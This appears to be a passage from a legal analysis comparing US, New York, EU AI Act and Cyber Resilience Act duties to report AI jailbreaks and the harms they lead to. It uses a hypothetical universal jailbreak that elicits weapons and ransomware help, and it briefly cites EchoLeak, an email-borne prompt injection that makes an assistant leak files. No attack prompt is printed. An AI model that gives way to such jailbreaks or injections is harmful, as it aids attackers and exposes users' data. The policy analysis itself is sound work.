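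New York came close to covering the researcher's discovery. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version of the act that legislators passed in June 2025 counted a "critical failure" of technical controls or the unauthorized use of a model as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for weapons instructions could have met that standard before any criminal used it.

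Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the bill closer to California's law. She was objecting to the bill as a whole, but her criticism is fair of the term "critical failure", which could mean a single successful prompt or the collapse of every safeguard. The new office may consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so it might make some jailbreaks reportable again.

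### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The law firm Freshfields explains that an incident counts only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harmful outcomes, including death or serious harm to health. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) left general-purpose models out of this duty. The Commission expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026, though the EU's later Digital Omnibus package may have postponed it. A general chat service is not usually a high-risk system, so the invented company would probably have nothing to report under Article 73.

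Article 55 is more relevant because it requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code puts jailbreaking under safety. Signatories must ensure that their safety measures, such as refusal training and filters, can withstand it. A separate security commitment covers theft of the model and unauthorized access to it.

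The deadline for a first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to require a report. A single death also meets the threshold, so the company would have to report the hospital attack within ten days, and probably within five because it was a cyberattack. A signatory would also have to report a suicide if it reasonably suspected that its chatbot had contributed, which neither state law would require.

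The duty to report the attack on the small firm is less clear. It was a cyberattack, but the code does not define a "serious" breach. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the code gives the act's definitions priority. The company could argue that a €200,000 loss is not serious harm to property and so does not have to be reported. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

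The AI Office could also learn of the researcher's discovery through the code. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if something materially undermines that justification, such as a near miss, which the code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. It must send the new version to the office within five business days of confirming the update.

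This is much weaker than a duty to report jailbreaks. The company decides whether the discovery undermines its justification, and its only deadline for writing the update is a "reasonable" time. The code also tells companies to leave a safety margin for people getting around their safeguards, so a company that had assumed some jailbreaks would succeed could argue that one more changes nothing. That would be harder to argue if its original report had listed a universal jailbreak among the conditions that would invalidate the justification.

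The researcher gains little from the code unless the company invited the testing. A signatory normally can't make the outside evaluators it chooses wait more than 30 business days to publish, but that protection might not cover someone who found the jailbreak as an ordinary user.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and hosted models

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products. Most of it applies from December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since September 11, 2026. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the reporting duty also covers products already on the market.

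According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an exploited vulnerability and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. Manufacturers file through a single platform used by national cybersecurity response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. A customer complaint or a news story can trigger the reporting deadlines, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026).

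According to Freshfields' guide to the act, a vulnerability is actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. The researcher's email would therefore not require a report. The ransomware attack might, regardless of how much damage it did, and even a failed attack could count. But it is uncertain whether the act covers a hosted model, or a jailbreak of one.

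The act covers software products and any remote processing that they need to work and that the manufacturer is responsible for. The company's phone app is a software product that can't answer questions without the model on the company's servers, so the act probably covers the model as part of the app. If the company offered the model only through a website, there might be no product as the act defines it, because the act generally leaves standalone online services to other laws.

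It is debatable whether other businesses that use the model must report its flaws. *AI in every product*, by the law firm CMS, takes the broad view that any business that builds a model into its own product is a manufacturer under the act, even if it reaches the model through another company's commercial service. On that reading, a bank whose app used the invented company's model could have to report a flaw it could not fix. On a narrower reading, the bank is responsible for its app but not for a rented model that it neither designed nor controls.

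It is harder to say whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. CMS names indirect prompt injection as a risk that manufacturers must consider, but does not discuss jailbreaks. A planted email that makes an assistant leak files, as in EchoLeak, fits the act easily because data gets out.

The best argument for including jailbreaks is that the act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and the criminal exploited one to attack a firm's computers. The argument against is that the chat service lost no data and kept working for everyone else. The act's definition of active exploitation also requires that the attacker acted without the system owner's permission. The criminal had permission to use the model but not to jailbreak it, and lawyers could disagree about which permission matters.

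If a jailbreak counts, it is unclear when the 14 days for the final report would begin, because blocking one wording of the prompt may not qualify as a fix.

### The US vulnerability clearinghouse

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, signed ten days before the government restricted Fable 5, creates no federal equivalent of these duties. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and help prioritise and distribute patches.

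The order does not mention jailbreaks, and they fit its wording poorly. A hospital can install a patch for its own software, but not for another company's refusal training. If the gang's ransomware relied on an unknown flaw in the hospital's software, the clearinghouse's remit would still cover that flaw, but probably not the prompt that got the model to find it.

The order separately directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This provision places responsibility for the attack on the user and creates no duty for the developer.

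### The three events compared

| Law and recipient | Researcher finds the jailbreak | Ransomware costs a firm €200,000 | Hospital attack contributes to four deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: Office of Emergency Services | No report | No report | Probably no report; 15 days if a catastrophic risk had materialised |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027: Department of Financial Services | No report | No report | Probably no report; 72 hours if a catastrophic risk had materialised |
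| AI Act, Article 73: national authorities | No report | No report for a general chat service | No report for a general chat service |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code: AI Office | Updated Model Report, if the jailbreak undermines the case for release | Five days, if the breach is "serious" | Ten days at most, probably five |
| Cyber Resilience Act: EU reporting platform | No report | 24 hours, if the act covers the jailbreak | 24 hours, if the act covers the jailbreak |
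| US clearinghouse | No duty | No duty | No duty |

The safety laws mostly require a report only after harm. California and New York set a very high threshold for that harm. The EU's code sets a much lower one, but it still has a fixed reporting deadline for incidents, whereas discovering a jailbreak may lead only to a revised document.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies something closer to the intent test. The same prompt becomes reportable when a criminal types it, even if no one is harmed. For a jailbreak, the Act is therefore the only one of these laws whose fixed deadline could apply before harm occurs. That deadline is the shortest in the table, but it is also one of the least certain to apply, because the Act is meant for products with security flaws and a jailbreak may not be a security flaw.

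None of the laws clearly requires the company to tell anyone promptly about the researcher's email, even though a warning could do the most good then, before the criminal and the gang have acted.

### The case against wider duties

One objection to making companies report every jailbreak is that regulators would receive too many trivial reports. If a company hears of 200 jailbreaks a week and an official needs half a day to assess each one, that company's reports would take 100 days of work a week, or 20 full-time officials. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies, and recommended a staff of 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. At this hypothetical rate, reports from five companies would occupy the entire recommended staff, and hundreds of reports about rude jokes could delay the assessment of one about a working weapon recipe.

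A duty to report only severe jailbreaks would reduce the number of reports, but someone would first have to define "severe". If companies rated severity themselves, they could avoid reporting a jailbreak by giving it a low rating. A broad duty could also discourage companies from looking for weaknesses, since better testing would give them more to report.

The other main objection is that notices could help attackers. California's legislators found that incident reports might contain information that "could threaten public safety" if the public saw them. Both states therefore exempt the reports from public records laws, and will publish only anonymised totals and similar information each year. The reports could still be stolen. SB 53 requires strict limits on access to reports about a developer's internal use of its models, but not on access to reports of incidents among the public.

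This risk depends heavily on what a notice contains. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, so a company could fill it in without revealing the prompt. The EU's code requires the final report on a serious incident to include the inputs that led to the harmful output and to explain how anyone got around the safeguards. But the company can file that report up to 60 days after resolving the incident, when the prompt should be less useful.

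A narrower duty could largely answer both objections. Developers would report only universal jailbreaks that give expert-level help with weapons or major cyberattacks, and would leave out the prompt. Officials would then receive few reports, and an attacker who obtained one could not simply copy the jailbreak from it. But officials would also have little evidence to check a developer's account against, so they would need the power to ask for a demonstration.
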